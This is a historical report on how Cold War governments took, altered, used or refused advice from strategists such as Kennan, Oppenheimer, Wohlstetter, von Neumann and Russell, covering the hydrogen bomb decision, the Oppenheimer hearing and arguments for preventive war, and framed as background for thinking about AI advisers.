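# How Cold War governments took or refused the advice of their best strategists, and what this implies for AI advisers

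## Who the Cold War strategists were and what it means for a government to take advice

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, and their allies, from the late 1940s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, both sides had hydrogen bombs by the mid-1950s, and by about 1960 both had missiles that could carry them between continents in half an hour. No general had fought a war in which both sides had such weapons, so governments took advice from mathematicians, physicists, economists and diplomats, whose authority did not come from military experience.

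In this report, a strategist is an analyst, scientist or planner who advises on the use of national power but has no authority to decide. Among the best known were the mathematician John von Neumann, the diplomat George Kennan, the analyst Albert Wohlstetter, the economist Thomas Schelling and, on the Soviet side, the physicist Andrei Sakharov. Leaders followed some of their advice, changed some and rejected some, and neither following nor rejecting it was reliably right. Historians still dispute how much difference the strategists made. Their record is useful now because leaders consult AI systems whose reasoning they cannot fully check.

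### The advisers and their channels

The civilian study of nuclear strategy began just after Hiroshima. Bernard Brodie, a 35-year-old naval theorist at Yale, read about the bombing in the newspaper and within days stopped working on sea power to start a book on the bomb, according to *Brodie and the Bomb* (*Air & Space Forces Magazine*, 2013). Schelling (1979), in *A Tribute to Bernard Brodie and (Incidentally) to RAND*, ranked Brodie first among the founders of what became an academic profession in the 1950s. Its leading figures worked at a handful of places, including Yale, Princeton, Harvard, MIT and RAND.

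RAND is a research corporation in Santa Monica, California. According to RAND's *Our History*, the US Army Air Forces set it up in 1946 under a contract with Douglas Aircraft to retain the civilian talent that had helped win the Second World War, and it became an independent nonprofit in 1948. Most of the early staff knew little about formal air strategy. James Digby, who worked there for forty years, recalled in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE* (1996) that one colleague had the library order Sun Tzu, the ancient Chinese writer on war. Another organised games of Kriegspiel, a kind of chess in which neither player sees the other's pieces.

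These civilian newcomers wanted to use scientific methods to make force a rational instrument of policy again. Many officers did not share their view of war. Buley, who has traced the civilians' "science of strategy", writes that military thinkers tended to regard war as the failure of politics and doubted that force had much political use.

RAND's founders gave it a broad mandate, ready access to Air Force decision-makers and a large say in what it studied. The arrangement was inherently strained because the Air Force was paying analysts who sometimes told it that its plans were wrong. RAND's own anniversary histories, which can be expected to favor it, describe a partnership that survived every quarrel, but they also record the quarrels.

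Scientists advised the government through their own committees. For several years after the war, the most influential was the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the American nuclear programme. President Truman added a Science Advisory Committee in April 1951 (AIP, *United States. Science Advisory Committee*). President Eisenhower upgraded it to the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Its eighteen scientists and engineers met in Washington two days a month and supervised panels of several hundred more. Primack and von Hippel (1974) write in *Advice and Dissent* that its main job was to give the president independent advice, as a check on the sometimes self-serving recommendations of the government's own agencies. By contrast, most of the 24 members of the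 Defense Science Board, which advised the Secretary of Defense, came from defence-related industries. President Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973.

The National Security Council, which Congress created in July 1947, is a committee of senior officials chaired by the president. A strategist's ideas usually reached it in a paper that a department had drafted. Under Truman, most drafts came from the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, whose first director was Kennan.

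How much the council mattered depended on the president. Truman disliked Congress legislating about who could advise him. According to the attendance figures in the White House's *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*, he went to the first meeting and then to only 10 of the next 55, so members learned to press their views on him in private. After the Korean War began in 1950, he missed only 7 of 71. Eisenhower chaired 329 of 366. Under him, departments drafted a paper, a Planning Board reworked it, the council debated it before the president, and a second board tracked how the decision was carried out. His assistant Robert Cutler called this procedure the "policy hill". Kennedy dismantled most of it and worked through improvised groups. An adviser with a good argument faced several rounds of criticism from rival departments in 1955, but might have needed to persuade only the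 right person in 1962.

### Four ideas the strategists worked with

Deterrence means preventing an attack by the threat of retaliation. A government that expects to lose its own capital if it destroys its rival's has a reason to hold back. Brodie set this out in 1946. He thought a good chance of retaliation would be enough, or even the attacker's belief that there was a good chance. He concluded that armed forces, whose main purpose had been to win wars, now had to prevent them.

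Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A country with a hundred bombers parked on two known airfields can start a nuclear war, but two well-aimed bombs may leave it unable to retaliate. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, used this distinction to argue against the common belief that peace was automatic once both sides had nuclear weapons. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American bombers with hydrogen bombs would deter even a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. He calculated that under an attack of that size, a bomber in a very strong shelter at its own separate site would have about one chance in a million of surviving. A bomber that survived would still need an order to take off, enough fuel, a way past the air defences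 and a target that civil defence had not evacuated. By 1961 second-strike capability was official policy. Kennedy asked for retaliatory forces able to survive a first strike, in a budget message that the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) counted among the most authoritative statements on the subject.

Systems analysis compares whole military programmes by cost and effect under stated assumptions, usually with numerical models. Quade (1972), in *Systems Analysis*, called it an attempt to help decision-makers with questions about "complex groupings of men and machines". For example, an air force might have 200 bombers, of which 10 per cent would survive a surprise attack. For the same money, it can buy 100 more bombers, which adds 10 survivors, or build shelters that raise the survival rate to 40 per cent, which adds 60. But if the enemy's missiles are more accurate than the analyst assumed, and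 the shelters raise survival only to 12 per cent, they add 4 survivors and buying more bombers becomes the better choice.

So the inputs matter as much as the method, and in the 1950s they were poor. Wohlstetter reported that the estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. He added that such errors were almost always optimistic.

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Suppose two rivals must each choose whether to build a new missile, and each is safer building it whatever the other does. Both build, and both end up poorer and no safer than if neither had. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, which RAND researchers studied at length in the 1950s. Von Neumann, a founder of game theory, consulted for RAND, as did Schelling, who applied the theory to nuclear strategy in *The Strategy of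 Conflict* (1960).

A president could read two first-rate advisers and find that they had reached opposite conclusions. Wohlstetter thought the nuclear balance was precarious. He named Kennan among the eminent people who thought it was stable, and Kennan had called the American worry about surprise attack obsessive.

### What can become of a piece of advice

Advice that reaches a government can have one of four outcomes. Suppose an analyst reports a gap in the country's northern radar line and recommends twelve new stations to close it.

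| Outcome | Meaning | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted | The government acts on the advice as given | It builds the twelve stations |
| Altered | The government acts on the advice in changed form | It builds four, in the districts of powerful legislators, and announces that the gap is closed |
| Used as justification | The government cites the advice for a decision it has already made | It promised the stations to a manufacturer last year, and now quotes the study in a speech |
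| Refused | The government does not act on the advice | It thanks the analyst and files the report |

Blame is hard to assign when a government alters the advice it takes. If bombers later slip between the four stations, critics will say the analyst's plan failed, even though the government never tried it.

Adoption and justification are even harder to tell apart, because in both cases the government does what the adviser recommended and says so. Often only the dates distinguish them. On 14 February 1942, the British Air Ministry ordered the bombing of German residential areas. In a paper for Winston Churchill dated 30 March, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, by then Lord Cherwell, calculated that bombing could destroy half the houses in Germany's large towns. Those dates make the paper look more like support for a policy already under way than the reason for it. But the novelist and civil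 servant C. P. Snow told the story at Harvard in 1960 as one of bad advice adopted, and Jardine retells it that way in *A Point of View*, where Lindemann persuaded Churchill and the bombing followed.

### Why advice is hard to judge

Whether a president follows a plan or refuses it, nobody finds out what would have happened if he had done the opposite. Wohlstetter warned in 1958 that the United States might lack the power to deter an attack at critical moments in the 1960s. No attack came. He may have been wrong about the danger, or the missile silos and submarines the country built in those years may have removed it.

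The outcome can also mislead about the quality of the decision. A leader who accepts a nine-in-ten chance of success on honest evidence has decided well, even if the attempt fails. With nuclear strategy, the greater risk is approving of a bad decision because it turned out well. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so judging by the outcome alone would make all advice about preventing one look successful, including advice that was contradictory. A policy that ran a one-in-three risk of catastrophe could have left the same peaceful record as one that ran no risk.

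Advisers also gain reputations for brilliance in hindsight. RAND's first report, a 1946 design for an artificial satellite, was probably not ignored by its sponsors, although Carl Builder, a RAND analyst writing in the 1996 volume, says that it drew little attention at the time and proved prophetic a decade later. Bruno Augenstein recalls in the same volume that General Curtis LeMay had asked for the report within three weeks, that a fuller study followed in 1947, and that the Air Force picked RAND to manage its satellite programme in 1948.

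Whether advice looks good can also depend on when it is judged. RAND researchers proposed pilotless combat aircraft in the 1970s, and Air Force pilots disliked the idea. Builder wrote in 1996 that the time for such aircraft, as their advocates had imagined them, had not yet come. Armed drones are now ordinary weapons, so the same proposal would look better today than it did in 1996.

For these reasons each case needs two tests, one of whether the reasoning was sound given what was known at the time, and one of how the advice turned out. Lindemann's estimate fails both. Henry Tizard, a chemist who also advised the government, checked the statistics in 1942 and found the estimate five times too high, and the postwar bombing survey found it ten times too high. Most cases are less clear-cut, and advice can pass one test while failing the other.

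### Opaque advice

Lindemann's figure also raises the question of how Churchill's ministers could have judged it. Advice is opaque when the recipient cannot check its reasoning step by step. In *Godkin Lecture Series at Harvard University; Lecture #1*, Snow (1960) thought it one of the strangest features of advanced societies that a few men settled the gravest questions in secret without fully understanding them. He meant choices that determine "in the crudest sense whether we live or die", Featherstone (1960) reported the next day in *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture*. Snow insisted that Washington, London and Moscow all made these choices in the same way. About seven weeks later, Eisenhower warned that policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite" (National Archives, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*).

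A leader may be unable to check advice because it is too technical. By Snow's account, everyone in 1942 agreed that if Tizard's lower figure was right, the bombing offensive was not worth concentrating on. The decision therefore depended heavily on a calculation that ministers could not do themselves. A second expert helps only up to a point, because if the two disagree, the layman must still choose between them on other grounds, and Lindemann was the one close to Churchill. Snow concluded that a lone scientist among non-scientists is dangerous, whoever he is.

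Secrecy is a separate obstacle that expertise does not remove. The British physicist Patrick Blackett had a Nobel prize and wartime experience of military analysis. In a 1956 book he judged it "fairly safe to disregard" the possibility that some secret invention had changed the military picture, and a few pages later he doubted reports that a hydrogen bomb could fit in an intercontinental missile. It could, and Wohlstetter pointed out that this one fact invalidated Blackett's calculations. Blackett can hardly be blamed for not knowing a secret, but he had little reason to be confident that no secret mattered. A president can usually see the secret material himself, but he loses outside critics, because the people best able to find a mistake in a secret paper may not have clearance to read it.

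The last obstacle is lack of time, which can keep even a leader with the training and the documents from checking advice. Eisenhower's Planning Board spent hundreds of hours reworking papers before the council saw them, and Cutler resigned in 1958, exhausted. A president with missiles on the way would have had less than half an hour. A plan for that situation has to be checked beforehand, when nobody has yet seen the crisis it is meant for.

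## Kennan, Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb, 1946 to 1950

Kennan's most influential advice went to readers who were ready to believe it. In February 1946 he was the second-ranking diplomat at the American embassy in Moscow, ill in bed and convinced that nobody in Washington listened to him. The Treasury wanted to know why the Soviet government was staying out of the World Bank. Kennan replied with the Long Telegram, a cable of some 8,000 words on Soviet foreign policy as a whole. He divided it into five parts so that it would not look "so outrageously long", according to Lukacs and Kennan's *From World War to Cold War* (1995).

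### The Long Telegram and containment

*George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (1946) began with the official Soviet doctrine that capitalist states encircled the USSR and could never live at peace with it. Kennan thought the doctrine plainly false and argued that Soviet leaders held to it because they needed it at home. In his view, they knew their regime was archaic and fragile, feared what Russians would do if they could compare it with the West, and could justify the dictatorship only by pointing to a hostile outside world. On this account, no American concession could reassure them.

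But Kennan also thought these leaders were cautious. Unlike Hitler, they had no fixed timetable and took no unnecessary risks, and they usually withdrew when they met strong resistance. He thought the West was much stronger, and that nobody knew whether the Soviet system would survive Stalin's death. He believed the United States could solve the problem "without recourse to any general military conflict". Most of his practical advice was about America itself, which he said should tell its public the truth about Russia, repair the faults of its own society, and offer Europeans a better future than the communists did.

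Kennan had argued much of this before. In 1941 he warned against treating Russia as a fellow defender of democracy, and in 1944 he wrote a long paper on the regime, both to no effect. He thought officials would have disapproved of the telegram six months earlier and found it redundant six months later. Leffler (2006), in *Remembering George Kennan*, shows how much Truman's view of the Soviets had already hardened. Weeks before the telegram, the president had written that he was "tired of babying the Soviets". Navy Secretary James Forrestal, who already feared Soviet power, used the telegram to advance his own plans. By calling Soviet fears neurotic, the telegram also spared its readers from deciding which of them were reasonable. Leffler objects that it left out the real causes of those fears. The war had killed 27 million Soviet people, and Stalin talked constantly about a German revival.

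So when Washington embraced Kennan's telegram, it was at least partly using advice as justification. American policy kept wavering through 1946, and The Foreign Service Journal (2004) finds that the telegram's only tangible effect was on Kennan's career. In 1947 Secretary of State George Marshall put him in charge of the new Policy Planning Staff.

The government acted on Kennan's advice about containment. He argued that outside the United States only four regions had the industry to fight a major war: Britain, Germany with its neighbours, Russia and Japan. Containment meant keeping Russia from controlling the other three, mainly by reviving their economies. He helped design the Marshall Plan of aid to Western Europe, and he pressed for the recovery of Japan. He disliked Truman's promise to support free peoples everywhere because it set no priorities.

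Others soon gave containment a more military meaning, and Kennan's own wording helped them. In a 1947 article signed "X", he called for "unalterable counter-force" wherever the Soviets encroached, but did not explain that he meant mostly political and economic force. According to the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, in November 1948 he drafted a National Security Council paper, NSC 20/4, which named "the domination of the world" as the Soviet leaders' ultimate aim. He wanted armed forces strong enough to back American diplomacy, but the Berlin blockade, the founding of NATO and the Soviet atomic bomb made policy more military than he wished. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Kennan's "X" Plus Fifty* (1997) describes him as especially upset by the result. By the autumn of 1949 he was losing influence with Dean Acheson, Marshall's successor.

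### The committee's case against the "super"

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed to answer it with a far larger weapon, which physicists called the super. The commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build it. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos laboratory when it built the first atomic bombs, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met on 29 and 30 October, and Kennan was among the officials they consulted.

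An atomic bomb releases energy by splitting heavy nuclei. The super would use an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Tritium, a rarer form that fuses more easily, would help start the reaction. Deuterium is cheap, so once the ignition worked, a designer could make the explosion larger by adding more. The General Advisory Committee (1949) expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones.

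No member favoured a crash programme. The committee's reasoning, taking the report and the majority's annex together, ran as follows:

1. A concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but only a full test could show whether a design worked.
2. The super's one advantage was its size, and the only targets of that size were cities full of civilians. Smaller versions would not be worth their cost compared with atomic bombs.
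3. The United States did not need it. If the Soviet Union used a super, America's large stock of atomic bombs could retaliate with comparable effect.
4. American work on the super would not deter the Soviets from building one, and it was far from certain that they would have one within a decade.
5. By holding back, the United States could set an example that put some limit on total war.

The members disagreed about how firmly to renounce the weapon. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the Harvard president James Conant, wrote that it "should never be produced". The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but thought the United States should hold back only if the Soviet Union pledged to do the same. Their proposal required little trust, because they thought the United States could probably detect another country's test from outside that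 country.

The committee did not oppose nuclear weapons, and in the same report it asked for more bomb material, more work on battlefield atomic weapons, and "boosters", which use a little fusion fuel to strengthen an atomic bomb. The government pursued all three, so it adopted much of the report even though it rejected the best-known recommendation.

### The case for building it

The commissioners put the question to Truman on 9 November 1949 in a memorandum, *Development of a "Super" Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949), which Lilienthal sent as the commission's chairman. The State Department published it in its documentary series, *Foreign Relations of the United States*. All five commissioners accepted the same technical premises. They agreed with the committee that the chance of building the weapon was better than even, but they were much less hopeful about the Soviets, who they thought could probably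 build it as quickly as the Americans could.

They reached different conclusions from these shared premises. David Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against the hydrogen bomb. Lilienthal thought it would deepen the country's false belief that atomic weapons were a cheap answer to its security problems. Smyth, who doubted that even the wisest people could predict events, pointed out that a decision to wait is easier to reverse than one to go ahead. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first, and to develop the bomb if that failed. Dean objected that publicly renouncing the bomb could give the Soviet Union a monopoly.

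Some scientists also campaigned for the hydrogen bomb, including Edward Teller, who had worked on it at Los Alamos during the war and returned there in 1949, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley. Both argued that the Soviets might already be working on one and that coming second would be disastrous. Members of Congress who visited the two laboratories came back enthusiastic.

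Strauss set out his own reasons in *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). He argued that the United States should never be less well armed than a possible enemy, and he did not expect "a government of atheists" to give up a weapon on moral grounds. He also thought the Kremlin would not believe a renunciation, and that if Washington reversed it during a crisis, the reversal would look like a threat. The commission had warned that about ten such bombs might dangerously pollute the atmosphere, but Strauss wrote that new studies had raised the number to many hundreds. He added that a panel including some of the committee's members had urged research on fusion bombs in 1945.

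The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) considered it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon if the United States did not. They expected one super to do the work of several atomic bombs, and they judged that military need outweighed the moral objections. At this stage they asked only for an effort to find out whether the bomb would work, not for a crash programme. But according to the committee, the only way to find out was to build one and explode it.

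Acheson first looked for a middle course. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Policy Planning Staff* (1949), he floated a pause on the hydrogen bomb of 18 to 24 months, "bilateral if possible, unilateral if necessary", while the American and Soviet governments negotiated. Paul Nitze, Kennan's deputy, thought the burden of proof lay with anyone who denied that the bomb would bring an advantage in power. Where that burden lay mattered a great deal, because opponents could not show that an unbuilt weapon would be useless and supporters could not show that it would work.

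### Kennan's memorandum and Truman's decision

Kennan gave his answer on 20 January 1950, in a 79-page memorandum that he later regarded as among the most important he wrote in government. He thought Washington was arguing about the hydrogen bomb before it had settled what nuclear weapons were for. If they were ordinary arms, to be used at once in a war with Russia, the country would always want more and larger ones, but a small stock was enough if they existed only to deter others from using theirs. Kennan wanted the United States to keep them only for deterrence, promise not to use them first, and try again for international control before committing itself to the hydrogen bomb.

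Kennan's colleagues objected mainly on military grounds. Hickerson (1950), in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for United Nations Affairs*, complained that the draft relied on Soviet good faith and treated atomic weapons as morally different from others that killed on a smaller scale. He saw no sense in giving up America's chief offensive weapon unless the Soviets made matching cuts in their own striking power. Kennan had also started from America's military weakness, warning in November that the country was so far behind in conventional arms that its whole policy might become tied to the bomb. He wanted to escape that dependence, but Hickerson did not think the country could do so safely.

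By then Acheson had given up the idea of a pause. Truman had asked him, Lilienthal and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson for a joint recommendation, and on 31 January they met Truman and recommended going ahead. Lilienthal signed the recommendation but tried to explain his doubts. The meeting lasted about seven minutes. According to Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. The three men said they could, and Truman replied that the United States then had no choice.

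Truman could not judge the physics, but he could ask his experts whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission had already answered that question in November 1949, and almost nobody in the government disagreed. But the members of its General Advisory Committee, who opposed developing the bomb, believed that the atomic stockpile would protect the country even if the Russians succeeded. Truman's question did not address that claim.

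In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950), Truman announced that the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work" on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal from the President's Secretary's Files (1950), he ordered the commission to determine whether the bomb was technically feasible. Foster recalled in a later Defense Department memorandum, *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, that Truman also directed work on the bomb's casing and carrier aircraft to begin at the same time, so the order already went beyond research.

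On the same day, Truman told the State and Defense Departments to review the country's aims in peace and war, now that the Soviets had the atomic bomb and might get the hydrogen bomb. Nitze, who had just succeeded Kennan at the Policy Planning Staff, led the work. The resulting National Security Council paper, *NSC 68*, compared four courses: keeping to current policy, withdrawing into isolation, going to war, and rapidly building up political, economic and military strength. It rejected preventive war and recommended the build-up.

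Kennan opposed NSC 68. He thought the Soviet threat was chiefly political and wanted to defend a few industrial regions. Nitze's group planned against what Soviet forces might become able to do, and treated a loss anywhere as a loss everywhere. Truman hesitated over the cost until North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and approved the paper's conclusions in September. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary until that month, had promised to hold defence spending below $13 billion a year, but by 1953 it was about $50 billion. Containment is a clear case of altered advice, because the government kept Kennan's aim and his name for it but replaced most of the means he had proposed.

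### Was a chance missed?

The dates of the tests settle some of the committee's claims.

| Date | Test | Approximate yield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 November 1952 | American "Mike", the first full hydrogen explosion, from a device too heavy to use as a weapon | 10 megatons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet bomb that got part of its energy from fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| 1 March 1954 | American "Bravo", using a design that could be made into a weapon | 15 megatons |
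| 22 November 1955 | Soviet hydrogen bomb of the full modern type, dropped from an aircraft | 1.6 megatons |

The committee judged the bomb's feasibility well. Los Alamos scientists still could not tell whether any hydrogen bomb would work when they wrote *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* in August 1950. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a better design, in which radiation from the atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before it burns. The Mike test followed three years after the committee's report. The committee had allowed five years, and Strauss had expected it to take two.

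The committee's judgement of the Soviets was worse. The Soviets had a partly thermonuclear bomb in under four years and a full one in six. The committee was also wrong to think that smaller hydrogen bombs would never be worth building. Within a decade they were light enough to fit on missiles. The Joint Chiefs came closer when they guessed that one hydrogen bomb could replace several atomic bombs.

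If Andrei Sakharov was right, the United States could not have stopped the Soviet hydrogen bomb project by setting an example of restraint. Sakharov joined the project in 1948, well before Truman's decision, and wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that nothing could have dissuaded Stalin from continuing. He thought Stalin would have seen an American pause as a trick or a sign of weakness, and exploited it either way. Sakharov was a physicist in his twenties at the time and had no access to Stalin's private thinking, but the project's early start supports his view. His account also confirms the committee's claim that American work on the super would not stop the Soviets.

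Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the committee without assuming that Stalin would have shown restraint. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, published in 1975 after the government declassified the report, he judged that the committee's advice had been basically correct. He reckoned that if the United States had waited for the Soviet test of 1953 before starting, it would have had its own hydrogen bomb at about the time of the Soviet one of 1955, or soon after. In the meantime it would have had a large atomic arsenal, and in November 1952 it exploded a pure fission bomb of half a megaton, over thirty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. On that timetable, waiting would have risked little. The timetable is the weak point, because it depends on American designers finding the Teller-Ulam idea about as quickly without a crash programme.

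McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, argued instead in the 1980s that Truman's government missed a chance by never offering the Soviets a ban on testing hydrogen bombs. Neither country could rely on a weapon it had not tested, and each could detect the other's large tests, much as Fermi and Rabi had said. Sakharov's evidence makes it unlikely that Stalin would have accepted. It is much weaker evidence about the men who took over when he died in March 1953, but Mike had already exploded by then. An offer in 1950 would probably have failed, but it would have done the United States little harm, and Truman never had a worked-out proposal to consider.

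### The Oppenheimer hearing

Oppenheimer stayed on the committee until 1952, and he stopped objecting to the hydrogen bomb's design after Teller and Ulam's discovery, which he called "technically sweet". By the end of 1953 Strauss was chairman of the commission. On 23 December its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a letter suspending his security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his communist friends and relatives before and during the war, which the government had known about for years. But Nichols also charged him with opposing the hydrogen bomb in 1949, partly by claiming that it was not feasible, although the report Oppenheimer had signed gave it a better than even chance of success.

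Oppenheimer answered the charges in *Oppenheimer Replies* (1954) rather than resign quietly, because he would not accept that he was unfit for public service. A three-man board heard the case that April and May. Teller testified that he would feel safer with the country's vital interests in other hands. Von Neumann, who had supported the hydrogen bomb, defended Oppenheimer's loyalty. Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, told the board that it was trying a man "pilloried because he had strong opinions", according to the transcript Polenberg edited as *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002).

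The board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and its majority called his conduct over the hydrogen bomb disturbing. The commission upheld the result by four votes to one on 29 June 1954, a day before the clearance was due to expire. In the majority opinion, Strauss based the decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations and disclaimed any judgement of his views on the bomb. Smyth, who had voted with Oppenheimer's side in 1949, cast the only dissenting vote. Oppenheimer never advised the government on nuclear weapons again. In December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the decision because the commission had broken its own rules.

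## The advice to attack the Soviet Union first, 1945 to 1955

Von Neumann, who supported the hydrogen bomb and defended Oppenheimer's loyalty, also wanted the United States to attack the Soviet Union while America still led in nuclear weapons. Some Air Force officers and a few people at RAND agreed with him. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell did too, with an important condition. They argued for preventive war, which is started to keep a rival from growing stronger, even though the rival is not about to attack. A pre-emptive attack is made on an enemy who is about to strike. Truman and Eisenhower both refused to start a preventive war.

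### Who advised what

Most of what is known about von Neumann's advice comes from an obituary in *Life* magazine, *Passing of a Great Mind* (Blair, 1957). According to Blair, after the defeat of Germany and Japan von Neumann urged the United States to build more powerful atomic weapons and use them before the Soviet Union had any. He thought world government was inevitable, but impossible to establish while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. Blair added that in 1950 von Neumann would tell people, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" and that if they proposed five o'clock, he would suggest one o'clock.

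Blair did not say when von Neumann made the remark or who heard it, and von Neumann was dead by the time it was published. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces the quotation from William Poundstone's book *Prisoner's Dilemma*, through a biography by Steve Heims, to Blair's obituary of von Neumann, the earliest known source. The obituary is weak evidence of von Neumann's exact words, but it is fair evidence of his opinions because Blair quoted his wife and several friends.

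No known document shows von Neumann formally giving this advice to a president. He had plenty of opportunity, since he was the Air Force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons and chaired its missile committee, and Eisenhower appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission in 1954. When he was dying, the defence secretary and most of the Air Force's leaders came to his hospital suite to consult him. Blair describes all this but mentions no such recommendation. Von Neumann may have made the case in private, but the proposals known to have reached the White House came from other people.

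Russell wanted to give the Soviet Union an ultimatum. In October 1945 he argued that nations setting up a democratic world government could justly fight a state that refused to join, by which he meant the Soviet Union, provided persuasion had failed and they could win without exhausting themselves. He soon demanded, more specifically, that Moscow accept the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy.

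Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes three kinds of advice: an ultimatum that its proposer expects to succeed, an ultimatum that its proposer expects to fail, and a plain call to attack. Until 1947 Russell expected an ultimatum to succeed and called it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. He rejected a plain call to attack. Weeks after Hiroshima he wrote to a friend that an American war on Russia within two years was the only thing that could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it.

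Russell's confidence did not last. In May 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, he wrote to Walter Marseille, an American correspondent, that communism had to be wiped out and that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war". That November he told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Russian policy did not change, there were three alternatives: war before Russia had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. Nigel Lawson, later Britain's finance minister, was there as a schoolboy and remembered the talk as a call to strike first. Russell complained that the press had misreported him. In 1953 he said that the story of his support for preventive war was a communist invention, but in 1959 he told the BBC that it was entirely true and that he did not repent.

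Scholars still argue over what to call Russell's position. Blitz denies that he advocated preventive war, because the Soviet government could have averted the attack by accepting the terms. Perkins replied that the label hardly matters as long as readers understand the condition. The condition separates Russell from von Neumann, who offered the Soviets no way to avoid attack. But it mattered less once Russell expected them to refuse, since an adviser who recommends an ultimatum he expects to be refused is in effect recommending war.

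The officers were more direct. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that an enemy who builds a force intended to destroy the United States has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force first is self-defence. In 1950 he told an interviewer that, given the order, he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week". The Air Force chief of staff dismissed him. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews had just made a similar case in Boston, where he spoke of "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace" (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, 2000). The RAND mathematician John Williams also supported preventive war. Brodie later described its supporters as "a very small but earnest minority".

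A milder version of the idea reached the White House in writing. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, the Joint Chiefs had a board led by Karl Compton, the president of MIT, evaluate the results. In its final report, in December 1947, the board wrote that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense", and asked for a new definition of aggression that would let American forces act before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to Truman with these paragraphs in brackets, and told him the choice was political and his to make. Forrestal, by then defence secretary, explained in a covering letter that the change would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile treats this as a proposal for preventive war, though it was at least as close to pre-emption, since it left open how imminent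 the enemy's attack had to be.

### The argument and its premises

The case for attacking needed four premises:

1. War with the Soviet Union is nearly certain.
2. The American advantage is shrinking, so a later war would be far worse.
3. An attack now would succeed.
4. The United States could keep what it had gained, with no new rival building the bomb afterwards.

The second premise was largely right. Time's *Background For War* (1950) explained that having more bombs than the Soviet Union would not help the United States, because 500 would settle a war as decisively as 50,000. It reported that most military men thought the Russians might soon have a couple of hundred, enough to destroy the centres of American industry. The National Security Council expected the Russians to be able to launch a heavy surprise attack within four or five years.

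The third premise was much weaker. While the United States had a nuclear monopoly, it had very few bombs. According to official figures released decades later, it had 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. By 1950 it had about 300, but the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb of its own. So the United States never had a large nuclear arsenal while the Soviet Union had none. Von Neumann made his best-known remark in 1950, when an attack could no longer prevent a Soviet bomb and could at most keep the Soviet stockpile small.

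Even a large strike might not have won the war. In 1949 a committee working for the Joint Chiefs studied the effect of atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities. The Harmon Report, which it produced, concluded that the bombing would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will to fight, and might even unite Russians behind their government. The committee still valued the bomb as the only quick way to do serious damage, but its findings did not support the idea that bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

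Anderson's promise also depended on knowing where to aim. American intelligence had few sources inside the Soviet Union and had expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came. Time pointed out that Anderson's "nests" must be bomb factories, and that destroying them would not eliminate bombs the Russians had already made and hidden. Nobody knew how many bombs there were, but the magazine guessed more than 10 and fewer than 60.

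An early war would also have endangered Western Europe. According to the National Security Council's paper NSC 68, the Joint Chiefs believed that in 1950 Soviet forces could immediately overrun all of it except perhaps Spain, Portugal and Scandinavia. The United States would then have had to bomb its allies' cities, invade, or leave the Soviets in possession. In a lecture in Amsterdam in October 1947, which the news agency NZPA reported, Russell predicted that a war after Russia had a store of atomic bombs would be the end of Western Europe, but the Soviet army did not need atomic bombs to reach the Channel.

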